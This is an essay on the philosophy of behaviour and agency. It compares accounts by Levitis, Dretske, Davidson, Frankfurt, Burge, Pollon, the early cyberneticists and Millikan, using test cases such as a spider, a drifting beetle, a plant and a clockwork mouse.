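# What makes something count as behaviour: mechanisms, explanation and the attribution of agency

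## The difference between doing something and having something happen

Behaviour is what a system does, as opposed to what happens to it. A spider building a web is behaving, but a beetle swept away by a strong current is not, even though it moves, perhaps faster and further than the spider. Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009) asked members of three scientific societies about both cases for *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, and hardly anyone disagreed about either. Psychologists, philosophers, biologists who study animals and some who study plants all rely on the distinction, but they disagree about what it is based on.

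The web comes from the spider, while the drifting comes from the water. This helps distinguish doing something from having it happen, but a change can come from an animal without being something the animal does. A rabbit's winter coat comes from the rabbit, and a horse's arthritis comes mostly from the horse, yet growing fur and becoming arthritic are not things an animal does in the way that a spider builds a web.

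Textbook definitions of behaviour are of limited help. In *What is behaviour*, Uher points out that many standard works on the subject never define it, and quotes a textbook that defines it as everything an animal does and how it does it. Levitis and colleagues object that such definitions, read literally, count development, breathing, thinking and even dying as behaviours. Defining behaviour as the movements of organisms also includes too much, because it would count a frog's travel round the Sun with the Earth.

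### What behaviour is not

Biologists usually distinguish behaviour from passive movement, the physiology of single organs, development, and information processing that leads to no response.

A beetle carried along by water is a clear case of passive movement. The water supplies the force and sets the direction, and a dead beetle of the same size and shape would follow much the same path. If a live beetle paddles, part of its path is its own doing, so a single journey can include both behaviour and passive movement.

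Physiology is harder to separate from behaviour. When food reaches the stomach, the stomach secretes digestive enzymes. The secretion comes from inside the animal, responds to a stimulus and benefits the animal, but Levitis and colleagues do not count it as behaviour because it is the work of one organ. They classify a response as physiology if its simplest and most useful explanation needs only processes in cells, tissues or organs. By this test, sweating in the heat is physiology, while moving into the shade because one is sweating is behaviour. Similarly, low blood sugar makes an animal hungrier, which is physiology, and the search for food that follows is behaviour. The test does not always give an answer. Levitis and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether a person's heart beating harder after a nightmare is a coordinated response of the whole person or just something the heart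 does.

The rabbit's winter coat is an example of development. Developmental changes are generally much slower than behaviour and depend mainly on a genetic programme, though the environment can adjust it. Levitis and colleagues classify anything that is arguably development as development rather than behaviour.

The last contrast is between behaviour and information processing that leads to no response. Suppose a person decides to do nothing tomorrow if it rains. The brain has processed information but has not yet produced a response. Levitis and colleagues do not count the decision as behaviour, although most of the biologists they asked did. They exclude it for consistency, because an animal also processes information when its hormones regulate one another or when one gene switches on the next, and nobody wants to call that behaviour.

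A guard dog that recognises its owner and does not bark (an example from Sherlock Holmes), by contrast, is behaving, because it has taken in information and restrained itself, which requires coordination among several systems of the body. An onlooker would see nothing happen in either the person's case or the dog's, and would have to know or guess what is going on inside to tell them apart.

The beetle is excluded because of where the force comes from, which is a fact about the beetle and the water, but the stomach is excluded because an explanation at the level of the organ is simpler and more useful. Levitis and colleagues likewise ask whether a borderline case of growth is most usefully seen as development. How useful an explanation is depends at least partly on who is explaining and for what purpose.

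### Event, behaviour, action, agency

An event is anything that happens, such as a log burning, an arm going up or a beetle drifting downstream. Philosophers of action narrow this wide class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* starts with fire, which is active when it burns a log, while the log is passive. Ants that build a nest, or a cat that stalks a bird, act in a sense that the fire does not. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle further distinguishes what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or making a phone call, from everything other animals do.

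In the sense that interests most philosophers, an action is behaviour that an agent carries out for a reason or guides as it happens. When a person raises an arm, the arm goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what else there is to raising it. If someone tickles a sleeper and her arm jerks upwards, the arm goes up without anyone raising it. The traditional answers to Wittgenstein's question are desires, acts of will and intentions.

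The answer, though, depends on the comparison one starts with. If a raised arm is compared with a twitching one, the difference seems to be something in the mind. If it is compared with a cat stalking a bird, both are active, so the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the human capacity to act on reasons. The spider and the beetle make a third comparison, in which it is far from obvious that reasons or intentions play any part. A correct account of human action could therefore fail to explain what the spider does.

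A sneeze shows how behaviour and action come apart. Pollen irritates the nose, and the chest, throat and face respond together, quickly and in order. This is much more than one organ at work, so it has a good claim to be behaviour. But the person has no reason for sneezing and does not steer the sneeze. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002), groups sneezing with coughing, blinking, blushing and thrashing about in a seizure. A person has "done" all of these in some minimal sense, while usually remaining passive throughout. (Coughs can go either way. People also cough on purpose, to get attention, and then the cough is an action.)

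Agency is the capacity to be the source of one's own goal-directed behaviour, and an agent is anything that has that capacity. Agency seems to require less than full-blown action does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses the example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls its leg movements, and they serve its purpose of getting from one place to another. We needn't assume that it weighed up its options first. People do a good deal at this level too, such as idly unwrapping a sweet without noticing.

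The 2002 entry distinguishes at least four levels: unconscious or involuntary behaviour, purposeful activity like the spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous action of self-conscious human agents. It also counts the spider's walk as "action" in a fairly weak sense. "Action" is clearer if we keep it for the upper levels and call the spider an agent that behaves.

Most philosophers treat actions as a class of events, and so try to find what distinguishes them from other events. *Agents and their actions* holds that actions are not events at all, but concedes that this makes no difference for most purposes, so the dispute can be set aside here.

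### The looser word, and mechanisms

Outside biology, "behaviour" can mean whatever a thing does. Examples in a talk abstract from the University of Oslo include chemicals reacting and a computer that starts behaving strangely after a visit to a website full of pop-up advertisements. According to the abstract, behavioural biologists usually use the word more narrowly, for a short-lived, reversible movement that an organism itself causes, acting as a whole.

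That formula excludes the beetle, which does not cause its own drifting, and the stomach, which is only part of the animal. It works less well for other cases. The reversibility requirement excludes arthritis but not the rabbit's thick coat, since the rabbit sheds it again in spring. And if behaviour has to be movement, the guard dog's silence no longer counts.

Philosophers of biology also use "behaviour" in a technical sense, paired with "mechanism". The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, due to the philosopher Stuart Glennan and others. It says roughly that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Earlier definitions included more conditions.

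- Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes, from some starting condition to some end.
- Glennan (2002) defined a mechanism for a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts. Stable generalisations must describe how a change in one part changes another.
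- William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) called a mechanism a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

The minimal definition drops the requirements of regularity and function, so a mechanism may work only once or serve no purpose. It still requires organisation, meaning that the parts interact to do something none of them could do alone. Parts whose properties merely add up form an aggregate.

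*Mechanisms in biomedical ontology* (Röhl, 2012) applies the definition to photosynthesis, among other examples. Photosystem I, one component of the machinery, takes in light energy and gives out chemical energy. The electrons that pass along the transport chain belong to the mechanism because they contribute to that conversion. Electrons in molecules that play no part in it are not components, even though they are part of the same material. One must therefore specify which phenomenon one wants to explain before one can say what is in the mechanism.

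A mechanistic explanation shows how a phenomenon came about or how something works. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it does this by describing the component parts, their activities, and the spatial and temporal limits on their organisation. A mechanism can relate to a phenomenon in several ways. It can produce the phenomenon through a chain of causes, as when a virus produces symptoms through a disease mechanism. It can underlie the phenomenon while it is happening, as the mechanism of the action potential (the electrical pulse of a nerve cell) does. It can also maintain a state, as when the body keeps its temperature within narrow limits.

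The word "behaviour" can mislead here. According to the original text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the phenomenon is the behaviour of the mechanism as a whole. Glennan's definition also uses the word. On this usage anything with a mechanism behaves, including the stomach, which was excluded earlier. The pancreas behaves when it releases insulin, and so does the atmosphere when it traps heat, since the greenhouse effect is one of the encyclopedia's examples of a mechanism.

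Levitis and colleagues use "behaviour" and "mechanism" almost as opposites. They use "behaviour" for what the whole individual or group does, and "mechanism" for what lies beneath it. For philosophers of mechanism, the two are relative to a level, so the release of insulin is the behaviour of the pancreas and also a working part of the mechanism that keeps a cat's blood sugar steady. Neither usage is wrong, but scientists apply the word "behaviour" even to gases, so the fact that they apply it to a plant or a cell does not show that it behaves in the sense in which the spider does and the beetle does not.

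Mechanism is also only one of the things a biologist may want to know. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about behaviour, which still organise much of the field. One can ask which nerves, muscles and glands a spider uses to build its web (mechanism), how the ability arises as the young spider grows (development), what the web does for survival and reproduction (function), and from what earlier uses of silk it evolved (evolutionary history). Levitis and colleagues note that function and evolutionary history explain how traits evolved, so they are unlikely to be confused with behaviour. Development and mechanism, however, are themselves traits of the organism, as behaviour is, which makes it hard to separate behaviour from growth and physiology. The four questions are also not enough to identify behaviour, because one can ask all of them about the rabbit's fur.

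### Where the line might come from

One possibility is that the difference between doing something and having something happen doesn't depend on how we see it. The spider would then have something the drifting beetle lacks, perhaps an internal source of movement, control over its legs or a goal, even if nobody watched it or tried to explain it. People who disagree about whether a plant behaves would be disagreeing about a fact, and better knowledge of plants ought to help settle it.

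The distinction may instead follow from how we explain an event. In *Best behaviour*, Muszynski and Malaterre (2019) come close to this view when they argue that biologists' intuitions about what counts as behaviour depend on features of the mechanistic explanation, including the mechanism's complexity. Two botanists who explain the same leaf movement differently might then classify it differently without either being mistaken about the leaf.

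The line between doing something and having something happen may be in the world, or it may follow from how we explain the event. These possibilities overlap, because the complexity of a mechanism is also a fact about the organism, but they give different answers when the explanation changes and the organism does not. Suppose a plant bends towards a window, and a physiologist then works out every step, from the pigment that absorbs the light to the uneven growth of the stem. The plant still bends exactly as before. If the line follows from the explanation, the bending may no longer be behaviour, whereas if the line is in the world, the physiologist's work has not changed whether it is.

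## Arguments from internal causes and control

The only difference between the spider and the drifting beetle may be that the spider's movement starts inside the spider and the beetle's starts in the water. Jacob (2000), in *Ce que pense un individu peut-il expliquer ce qu'il fait?*, gives the example of a physiotherapist who takes a patient's head in both hands and turns it ninety degrees to the right. This turn happens to the patient, but if she turns her own head just as far, it is something she does, because the cause of the movement is in her brain.

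Four less obvious cases help test this view and its rivals. A heart beats. A doctor taps a patient below the kneecap and the lower leg kicks. A plant bends towards a window. Someone winds up a clockwork mouse and lets it go, and it runs across the floor.

### Dretske's account

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the idea of internal causes in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains his account with a rat that presses a lever to get food. If an experimenter pushes the rat's paw down, the paw moves in the same way, but the rat has not pressed the lever. When the rat does press it, an internal state, which Dretske calls C, causes the movement, M. The behaviour is the whole process of C causing M, and the movement is only its visible end.

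Dretske distinguished the process from the movement to show how reasons can explain behaviour even if neuroscience can explain every movement. Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is a beer in the fridge. A neuroscientist could in principle explain every movement of his legs by nerve signals and muscle contractions, without mentioning beer. If both explanations are about the same thing, the neuroscientist's seems to make Fred's reasons superfluous. Dretske's answer, as Ludwig (1993) describes it in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, is that they are about different things. Explaining why a woman's arm went up means explaining a movement, while explaining why she raised it means explaining why something in her caused that movement.

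That "why" can mean two things. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend's house where the garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the bent strip closes a circuit, and current flows to a motor that opens the door. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the process started when it did. A visitor could learn everything about the strip and the current and still wonder why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did the wiring as a joke. Whatever led to the wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why a bent strip leads to an open door rather than to something else.

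In animals, learning can connect an internal state to a movement. Suppose the rat gets food only if it presses the lever while a light is on. From the start, some state in its brain occurs when the light is on, and so indicates the light, but this state has no effect on the paw. After enough rewards, the state begins to cause presses, and it gains this effect because it indicates the light. Dretske says that the state now represents the light, and he treats it as a simple kind of belief. The light triggers each press, but the rat responds by pressing because the brain state indicated the light during training. Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the same distinction to argue that facts about representation can structure behaviour that biological events trigger.

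On Dretske's account, behaviour is the process of an internal cause, C, producing a movement, M, so a complete physiological explanation is compatible with behaviour. A physiologist who works out every step between the light on a plant and the bend in its stem has described in detail how C causes M.

### Where "internal" lets in too much

Dretske's definition requires only that something inside the system cause the movement. This cause need not be a brain or involve thought. All four test cases meet this requirement, or come close.

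The heartbeat meets the definition, since cells in the heart produce the electrical pulse that makes the muscle contract. But these cells are inside both the heart and the person, so the definition does not settle which of the two is behaving. The clockwork mouse also meets it, because its spring turns its wheels. If the spring is slack and a child pushes the mouse, it is merely being moved, like the rat's paw in the experimenter's hand. The plant qualifies too, because processes in its cells produce the uneven growth that bends it. *The Nature of Consciousness*, an online summary of theories of mind, reports that Dretske accepted that plants and machines behave.

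The knee-jerk is harder to classify. The tap comes from outside, but the signal that makes the thigh muscle contract comes from the patient's own spinal cord. Lockery and Stich write that in genuine behaviour "a salient aspect of the cause" is internal. A neurologist testing the patient's nerves may find the spinal cord salient, while a bystander who wonders why the patient's leg moved will point to the hammer. Which cause is salient therefore depends at least partly on what someone wants to explain, even though the location of each cause does not.

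Many other things have internal causes. Jacob, who largely follows Dretske, counts snoring and vomiting as behaviour, though not as intentional behaviour. If behaviour can be any outward change, not just movement, the rabbit's winter coat also counts. A volcano erupts because of pressure inside it. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) contrasts a wolf stalking its prey with the wolf's stomach digesting it. Both processes have causes inside the wolf, so the location of the cause cannot distinguish them. The paper suggests that understanding the hunt, unlike understanding digestion, involves something like the intentional stance, which means treating the wolf as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

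A cause can even be inside an animal without being the animal's own. Some parasitic flatworms, for example, grow into the eyestalks of snails and pulsate there. This makes the eyestalks throb, but the throbbing is something the worm does to the snail.

Dretske can reply that the appeal to internal causes was only meant to separate behaviour in a broad sense from passive movement, and that a further condition picks out the behaviour that interests psychologists. In Jacob's version, behaviour is intentional if internal states that represent something guide the movement. Snoring, the heartbeat and the clockwork mouse all fail this condition. The reply is reasonable, but it means that representation, not the location of the cause, separates the wolf's hunting from its digestion.

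Ludwig argues that Dretske's account of representation fails. The rat's brain state comes to represent the light only when it begins to control the paw because it indicates the light. By then it already causes the presses, so its representing the light can't explain why it causes them. The explanation is that the state indicated the light before it represented anything. A defender could say that citing the representation is a way of pointing to these earlier facts, but Ludwig asks why we don't then just cite the earlier facts. He adds that if we learned that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he did by his reasons, though there would be no history of learning to point to.

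The objection does not affect the claim that behaviour is a process in which an internal state causes a movement. If Ludwig is right, though, Dretske loses his method for narrowing the very large class of processes that fit this description.

### Davidson's reasons and the nervous climber

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is about actions, a much smaller class than behaviour. Davidson holds that an action needs a particular kind of internal cause, a reason. Jaegwon Kim notes in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010) that Dretske started from this idea.

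Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, explains the theory before arguing against it. A "primary reason" consists of a favourable attitude (such as a desire, an urge or a moral view) towards actions of some kind, and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Someone who flips a switch may want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will do it. She flips it intentionally only if this desire and belief cause her to. Davidson thinks only events can be causes, so strictly the cause is the onset of the desire or the belief, as when she notices the switch.

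The theory also makes an action intentional only under some descriptions. A man who kicks a ball may shorten the life of the grass with the same movement, but kicking the ball is the only thing he does intentionally. People can describe the movement however they like, but whether a reason matching their description caused it is a fact about the man.

The mechanism Davidson requires is therefore a mind with beliefs and with desires or something like them. None of the four test cases is an action by this standard. A person may want her heart to keep beating and believe that this will keep her alive, but the desire and belief do not make it beat. A patient may hope that his leg will kick, to show that his nerves are healthy, but the tap causes the kick.

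The plant and the clockwork mouse seem to have no beliefs or desires. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a reason for not attributing them to very simple systems. He argues that a thermostat does not call for an explanation in terms of thoughts and goals, because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does. The same is true of a mouse that only runs until its spring is slack. On this argument, whether a system has beliefs depends on which explanations are available, and someone who knew nothing about the spring might reasonably reach a different conclusion about the mouse.

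Davidson's theory has trouble with the spider too. According to *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon 2019), Davidson held that animals cannot have the required mental states because they lack language. He was defining action, so this does not mean that animals do not behave, but his theory hardly explains how a walking spider differs from a drifting beetle. Elisabeth Pacherie thinks that philosophers who start from human intentional action generally find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler.

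The best-known objection concerns people, however, and Davidson raised it himself in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. He had a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right cause leads to the right result in the wrong way.

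One common repair requires the intention to guide the movement according to a plan. Di Nucci tests this with another example, in which a gunman's shot misses his victim but wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser can say that the gunman planned to hit her in the chest with a bullet, so her death did not follow the plan. But suppose the bullet hits her in the chest, a bullet-proof vest stops it, and the impact knocks her onto a knife that kills her. The plan would then have to rule out knives too. However much detail is added, another accident can be imagined, and the plan soon becomes more detailed than any that people actually have. Even a perfect match with the plan is not enough, because an invisible superhero might have steered the bullet to exactly where the gunman had aimed it.

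Markus Schlosser proposes instead that an intention must cause the movement in virtue of its content. He argues that nervousness breaks this connection because it has no content. Di Nucci replies that the climber became nervous because of what he intended, since an intention to have a drink after the climb would not have loosened his grip. He concedes that the climber's intention does not cause the movement in the way that wanting a cup of tea leads someone to boil the kettle. His reply shows that Schlosser has not yet said what the right kind of causation is, but it leaves open whether someone else could.

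A simpler explanation of why the climber did not act is that he had lost control of his hands. A defender of Davidson can also require control, but must then give up the claim that an event counts as an action solely because of what caused it.

### Frankfurt on guidance

Harry Frankfurt made control the centre of his account in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He thought action depends on whether the person guides the movement while it is going on, and that causal theories were wrong to concentrate on what happens before it begins.

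Frankfurt begins by defining purposive movement as movement that is open to adjustments that make up for interference, where whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. If a puff of air pushes a spider sideways as it crosses a table, its legs adjust and it keeps going. The puff explains why the spider went off course but not why its legs bring it back, so some independent mechanism in the spider must produce the adjustment.

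The adjustments need not take place. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a driver lets his car coast downhill and is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. The climber may have had the same wish as a man who coolly lets go, but the climber could no longer tighten his grip.

A movement can be purposive without being an action. When the light fades, a person's pupils dilate, and a mechanism in the body controls how far. Frankfurt counts this movement as purposive but not as the person's action, because the mechanism, rather than the person, guides it. A spider, by contrast, guides its own legs. For action, Frankfurt therefore requires a mechanism that is ready to correct the movement and whose activity counts as the agent's own guidance. He does not require beliefs, intentions or language.

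Applied to the test cases, his account gives more varied results than either Dretske's or Davidson's.

- The heartbeat resembles the pupils. When blood pressure falls, sensors in the arteries signal to the brain, which speeds up the heart. The regulation is purposive, but the person does not guide it.
- The knee-jerk is over too quickly for much correction, so it may not even be purposive. (The same reflex does make useful corrections when a standing person's knee starts to give way.) In neither case does the person guide the movement.
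- If someone turns the plant's pot round, the stem gradually bends back towards the window. This looks purposive, but it is unclear whether the plant guides the bending or only a mechanism inside it does. A person can be contrasted with her pupils, but it is hard to say what in a plant would play the part of the person.
- The clockwork mouse runs into a chair leg and its wheels go on spinning. Nothing in it makes up for the obstacle, so its movement is not purposive.

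Whether a movement is purposive in this sense does not depend on how anyone explains it. Anyone can turn the pot as a test, and the result is the same whether or not they know about the pigment and the uneven growth.

Frankfurt used the spider against theories like Davidson's because it is the source of its own movement although, he assumes, it has no intentions. *Mind and Reality*, a set of lecture notes, questions this assumption and cites a review of research on spider cognition. If spiders do have intentions, Frankfurt needs a different example. But people can tell that the spider is walking, and not being blown along by the wind, before they have any view about its intentions, so their judgement probably doesn't depend on attributing intentions to it.

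Alfred Mele's objection is more serious, because it suggests that guidance is Davidson's theory in another form. The coasting driver is satisfied with his speed and direction. To be satisfied he must want something, and presumably he goes on coasting because he wants to. Di Nucci answers that Mele needs to show that the driver must have such a desire or intention, but has shown only that he could. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home, not to coast, and does not interfere because coasting takes him there.

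Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's discussion of a bystander who does not jump into the water to save a drowning child. Sartorio argues that the bystander fails to jump in because he never forms the intention to, not because he forms an intention not to. Likewise, the driver may leave the wheel alone because he lacks the intention to touch it.

This reply refutes the claim that every movement must have a matching intention. It does not show that guidance is possible without a mind, since a driver who wants to get home still has desires and intentions. The spider is a better example of guidance without a mind, provided that it has no desires or intentions.

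Frankfurt also has to say what makes some mechanisms the agent's own. It would be circular to say that agents guide a movement by performing an action of guiding it. Di Nucci avoids the circle by treating guidance as a readiness to intervene. But the mechanism that widens the pupils is also ready to adjust them, and the idea of readiness doesn't explain why that mechanism isn't the person.

### Burge and the whole organism

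Tyler Burge offers a way to tell whose guidance it is. In a 2009 paper and his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he describes "primitive agency", which he thinks probably extends to single-celled organisms such as amoebae and paramecia. He thinks other philosophers have over-intellectualised agency by tying it to beliefs and intentions. As Pollon explains, Burge starts from examples that seem plainly active, including swimming, eating, mating and navigating. Humans, fish and paramecia all swim, so on his view all three act.

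In Burge's view, each of these examples involves a coordinated, functional movement by the whole organism, and the movement comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from its subsystems. When a paramecium feeds, it turns its body so that its gullet opening faces the food, and Burge attributes this turn to the whole organism. The gullet then expands, but this is something a part does. Proteins also pass through the cell's membrane, which does not involve the behaviour of the whole organism at all.

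This account fits Frankfurt's examples well. A subsystem controls the pupils, while the spider as a whole crosses the table. Likewise, a part of the body produces a heartbeat. Burge does not count the knee-jerk as behaviour, because he attributes such a simple reflex to a part of the body and not to the whole individual. Sneezing and shivering are intermediate cases. The whole animal sneezes, and sneezing clears its airways, but sneezing normally does not come from the animal's central capacities, so Burge calls it passive behaviour. The clockwork mouse is not an organism, and its running does not help it survive. Burge holds that plants do not behave, a view that Pollon calls somewhat idiosyncratic and contrary to that of biologists.

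This account depends heavily on the word "central". A sneeze is functional and involves the whole animal, so only its lack of a central source prevents it from being an action. The word is fairly clear when applied to animals with a central nervous system, but Pollon objects that Burge does not explain what it means in a paramecium, which has no nervous system.

The obvious candidate for a cell's control centre is its nucleus, which regulates nearly everything in the cell by switching genes on and off. If regulation by the nucleus makes a movement an action, then everything a single-celled organism does is an action, and Burge can no longer distinguish action from passive behaviour.

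If the centre must instead control the movement directly, cell division qualifies but swimming doesn't. When certain algae swim in response to light, sensors in the cell membrane detect the light and charged particles flow into the cell. This changes the beat of the appendages that propel the cell, which changes its direction without the nucleus steering it. Swimming was one of Burge's model examples of action, so he cannot mean "central" in a sense that excludes it.

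In Burge's defence, he never claimed to give a definition. He says that his account is based on examples and that his description of them is only a guide. People could recognise clear cases of many things long before anyone could say what those cases had in common, and biologists may yet discover what unites the active movements of single cells. Pollon answers that, if the account is read this way, no discovery about organisms could count against it. Burge's account would even be compatible with the theory he set out to oppose, that only creatures with beliefs and intentions can act.

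Pollon may be asking too much of an account at such an early stage. A defender could also look for coordination across the cell instead of a controller inside it. When a paramecium bumps into something, a change in voltage spreads over its membrane and its hairlike cilia reverse their beat together, so the whole cell backs away. But relying on examples does little to settle the disputed cases. Burge's examples are mostly things that animals do, so it isn't surprising that what plants do doesn't resemble them.

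Other accounts try to explain control without relying on a control centre or a list of examples. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) connects control with hierarchical structure and goal-directedness. Pollon proposes that an organism has basic agency if it can move through its surroundings towards the best overall place for it to be, given needs that often compete. He bases this on a freshwater alga that swims in response to light and on the water flea *Daphnia*, which moves up and down in the water over the course of a day. Both use several kinds of sensory information, and the position they take is a compromise between their needs.

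This proposal can be checked against what organisms do, whereas Pollon thinks Burge's cannot. It also gives a definite answer in each of the four test cases, none of which counts as agency. The clockwork mouse travels but has no needs to balance, and neither a heartbeat nor a knee-jerk moves the organism to a better location. The plant's stem bends to follow the light, but the plant stays in one place.

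## Arguments from goals, functions and self-maintenance

When a puff of air pushes Frankfurt's spider off course, its legs bring it back, and we naturally say they do so because the spider is going somewhere. Several accounts build on this thought, defining behaviour or agency more by what a movement is for than by where it begins. They differ on whether a movement gets its purpose from its outcome, its evolutionary history, the consequences that have shaped it, or the organism's need to keep itself alive.

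### Purpose in machines and animals

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces to this work a short and influential paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper proposed that scientists could study machines and organisms in the same way, by examining what an object does to its surroundings and what its surroundings do to it. This approach deliberately leaves out how the object works inside.

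Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define behaviour as "any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings". By this definition, the drifting beetle behaves, and so does a thrown stone. They admit that the word would be too broad to be useful on its own, so they divide behaviour into kinds.

- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside. A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays in the air around it.
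- Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock moves in an orderly way, but not towards any such condition.
- Purposeful behaviour is governed by feedback, or "teleological", if signals from the goal correct it along the way. The feedback is negative, meaning that the object acts to reduce the remaining error. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for correction, so the strike is purposeful without feedback.
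- Behaviour governed by feedback is predictive if the object anticipates where its goal will be. An amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be.

Suppose a thermostat controls an oil-fired heating system. The system warms the room, so it behaves, and it burns oil from its own tank, so its behaviour is active. Its goal is a certain room temperature, such as twenty degrees. The thermostat switches the boiler on and off according to the difference between that temperature and the actual one, which is negative feedback. An ordinary thermostat is not predictive, but one that switched the heating on early because the house warms up slowly would be.

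If the object is only the thermostat on the wall, its behaviour looks passive, like the bird's, because it switches a current that comes from elsewhere. Since only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme, the thermostat has no purpose, although the heating system does. The only difference is where we draw the boundary of the object. By the same rule, a vulture that soars in search of a carcass has no purpose, though it surely does have one.

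A homing torpedo fits the scheme better, and Rosenblueth and colleagues use it as their example of a machine with a purpose of its own. It carries its own fuel and steers by signals from the target, so it turns when the ship turns. A torpedo that always heads for the ship's present position is like the amoeba, while one that aims ahead of the ship is like the cat. A gun has no purpose of its own, since whoever holds it can also fire at random.

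The comparison between machines and organisms also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is to control feedback in purposeful movement. If a machine that follows a light corrects itself too strongly, it overshoots and swings back and forth more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The scheme for sorting examples of behaviour therefore also led to a claim that physiologists could investigate.

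It also answered an old objection to explaining movements by goals, which was that something in the future would have to cause something in the present. The torpedo responds to the error that exists now, and the same kind of explanation works even if it never reaches the ship.

### Taylor's objection

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions are far too broad. He pointed out that, under them, a still object behaves if the things around it are moving, because its relation to its surroundings changes. A rock on a river bed would then be behaving because water flows past it.

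The definition of a goal has a similar problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues call a goal a "definite correlation" with another object or event, but never define "correlation". Taylor takes the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship. Suppose the clockwork mouse crosses the floor and its spring runs down just as it reaches a chair leg. The mouse supplied its own energy and ended up in a definite spatial relation to the chair. It seems that anyone who likes can interpret the chair leg as its goal.

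Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that the mouse received no signal from the chair, whereas the snake saw the frog before it struck. But they also call a machine purposeful if someone has set it to run into a lamp, even if it cannot detect light. This machine is no different from a clockwork mouse that a child has pointed at a chair, so if the lamp is a goal and the chair is not, the difference must lie in what someone wanted.

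Taylor argued that it is hard to identify the goal of anything inanimate without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that homes in on propeller noise, for example, might turn to follow a noisy decoy. It has succeeded if its goal is the loudest source of noise, but failed if its goal is the ship. Its builders would certainly say that it failed, but its movements are consistent with either goal.

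Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same issue of Philosophy of Science (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they describe a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were steering it instead of a human driver.

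It makes very little difference to the man in the road, because the car swerves after him when he dodges in either case. The example shows that we can recognise a pattern of pursuit without knowing what produces it, but it doesn't answer the objection about the decoy. A driver who only wants to frighten the man might steer the same way until the last moment.

Taylor tied purpose to belief and desire. He used both words broadly, so a man whose chair collapses under him "believed" it would hold even if he never thought about it. His account explains how the two drivers differ, but it has the same difficulty with the spider as Davidson's theory.

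### Functions from natural selection

The philosopher Ruth Millikan identifies a movement's purpose by its history. Her essay *What is Behavior?* (1993) starts from a practical problem in studying animals. A rabbit that runs from a fox is also flattening the grass, warming the air and perhaps getting closer to the nearest church. All these descriptions are true, but a biologist would record only the escape as behaviour.

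Millikan identifies the escape by its function, roughly the effect for which natural selection preserved it. Earlier rabbits that ran away left more offspring because running took them away from predators, not because it flattened the grass. Millikan defines behaviour as an outward change in an organism, where the change has a biological function that it normally performs through the environment or by altering the organism's relation to the environment.

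On Millikan's account, the heartbeat is not behaviour, because it performs its function inside the body. The knee-jerk probably is, since the reflex helps to stop the knee giving way. When a doctor's hammer sets it off, the kick doesn't help the patient, but it still has the function for which the reflex evolved. A plant's bending towards the light also qualifies. The rabbit's winter coat seems to qualify too, if its function is to keep out the cold or hide the rabbit in snow. Millikan's conditions are therefore better for choosing among descriptions of a movement than for separating behaviour from development.

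A history of selection also lets us say that a behaviour has failed. Some insects that breed in water lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because the shiny surface looks like water to them. Millikan can describe this as an unsuccessful case of laying eggs in water, because that is what the behaviour evolved to do. If we judged the insects' goal only by where they end up, we might conclude that their goal was to reach a car.

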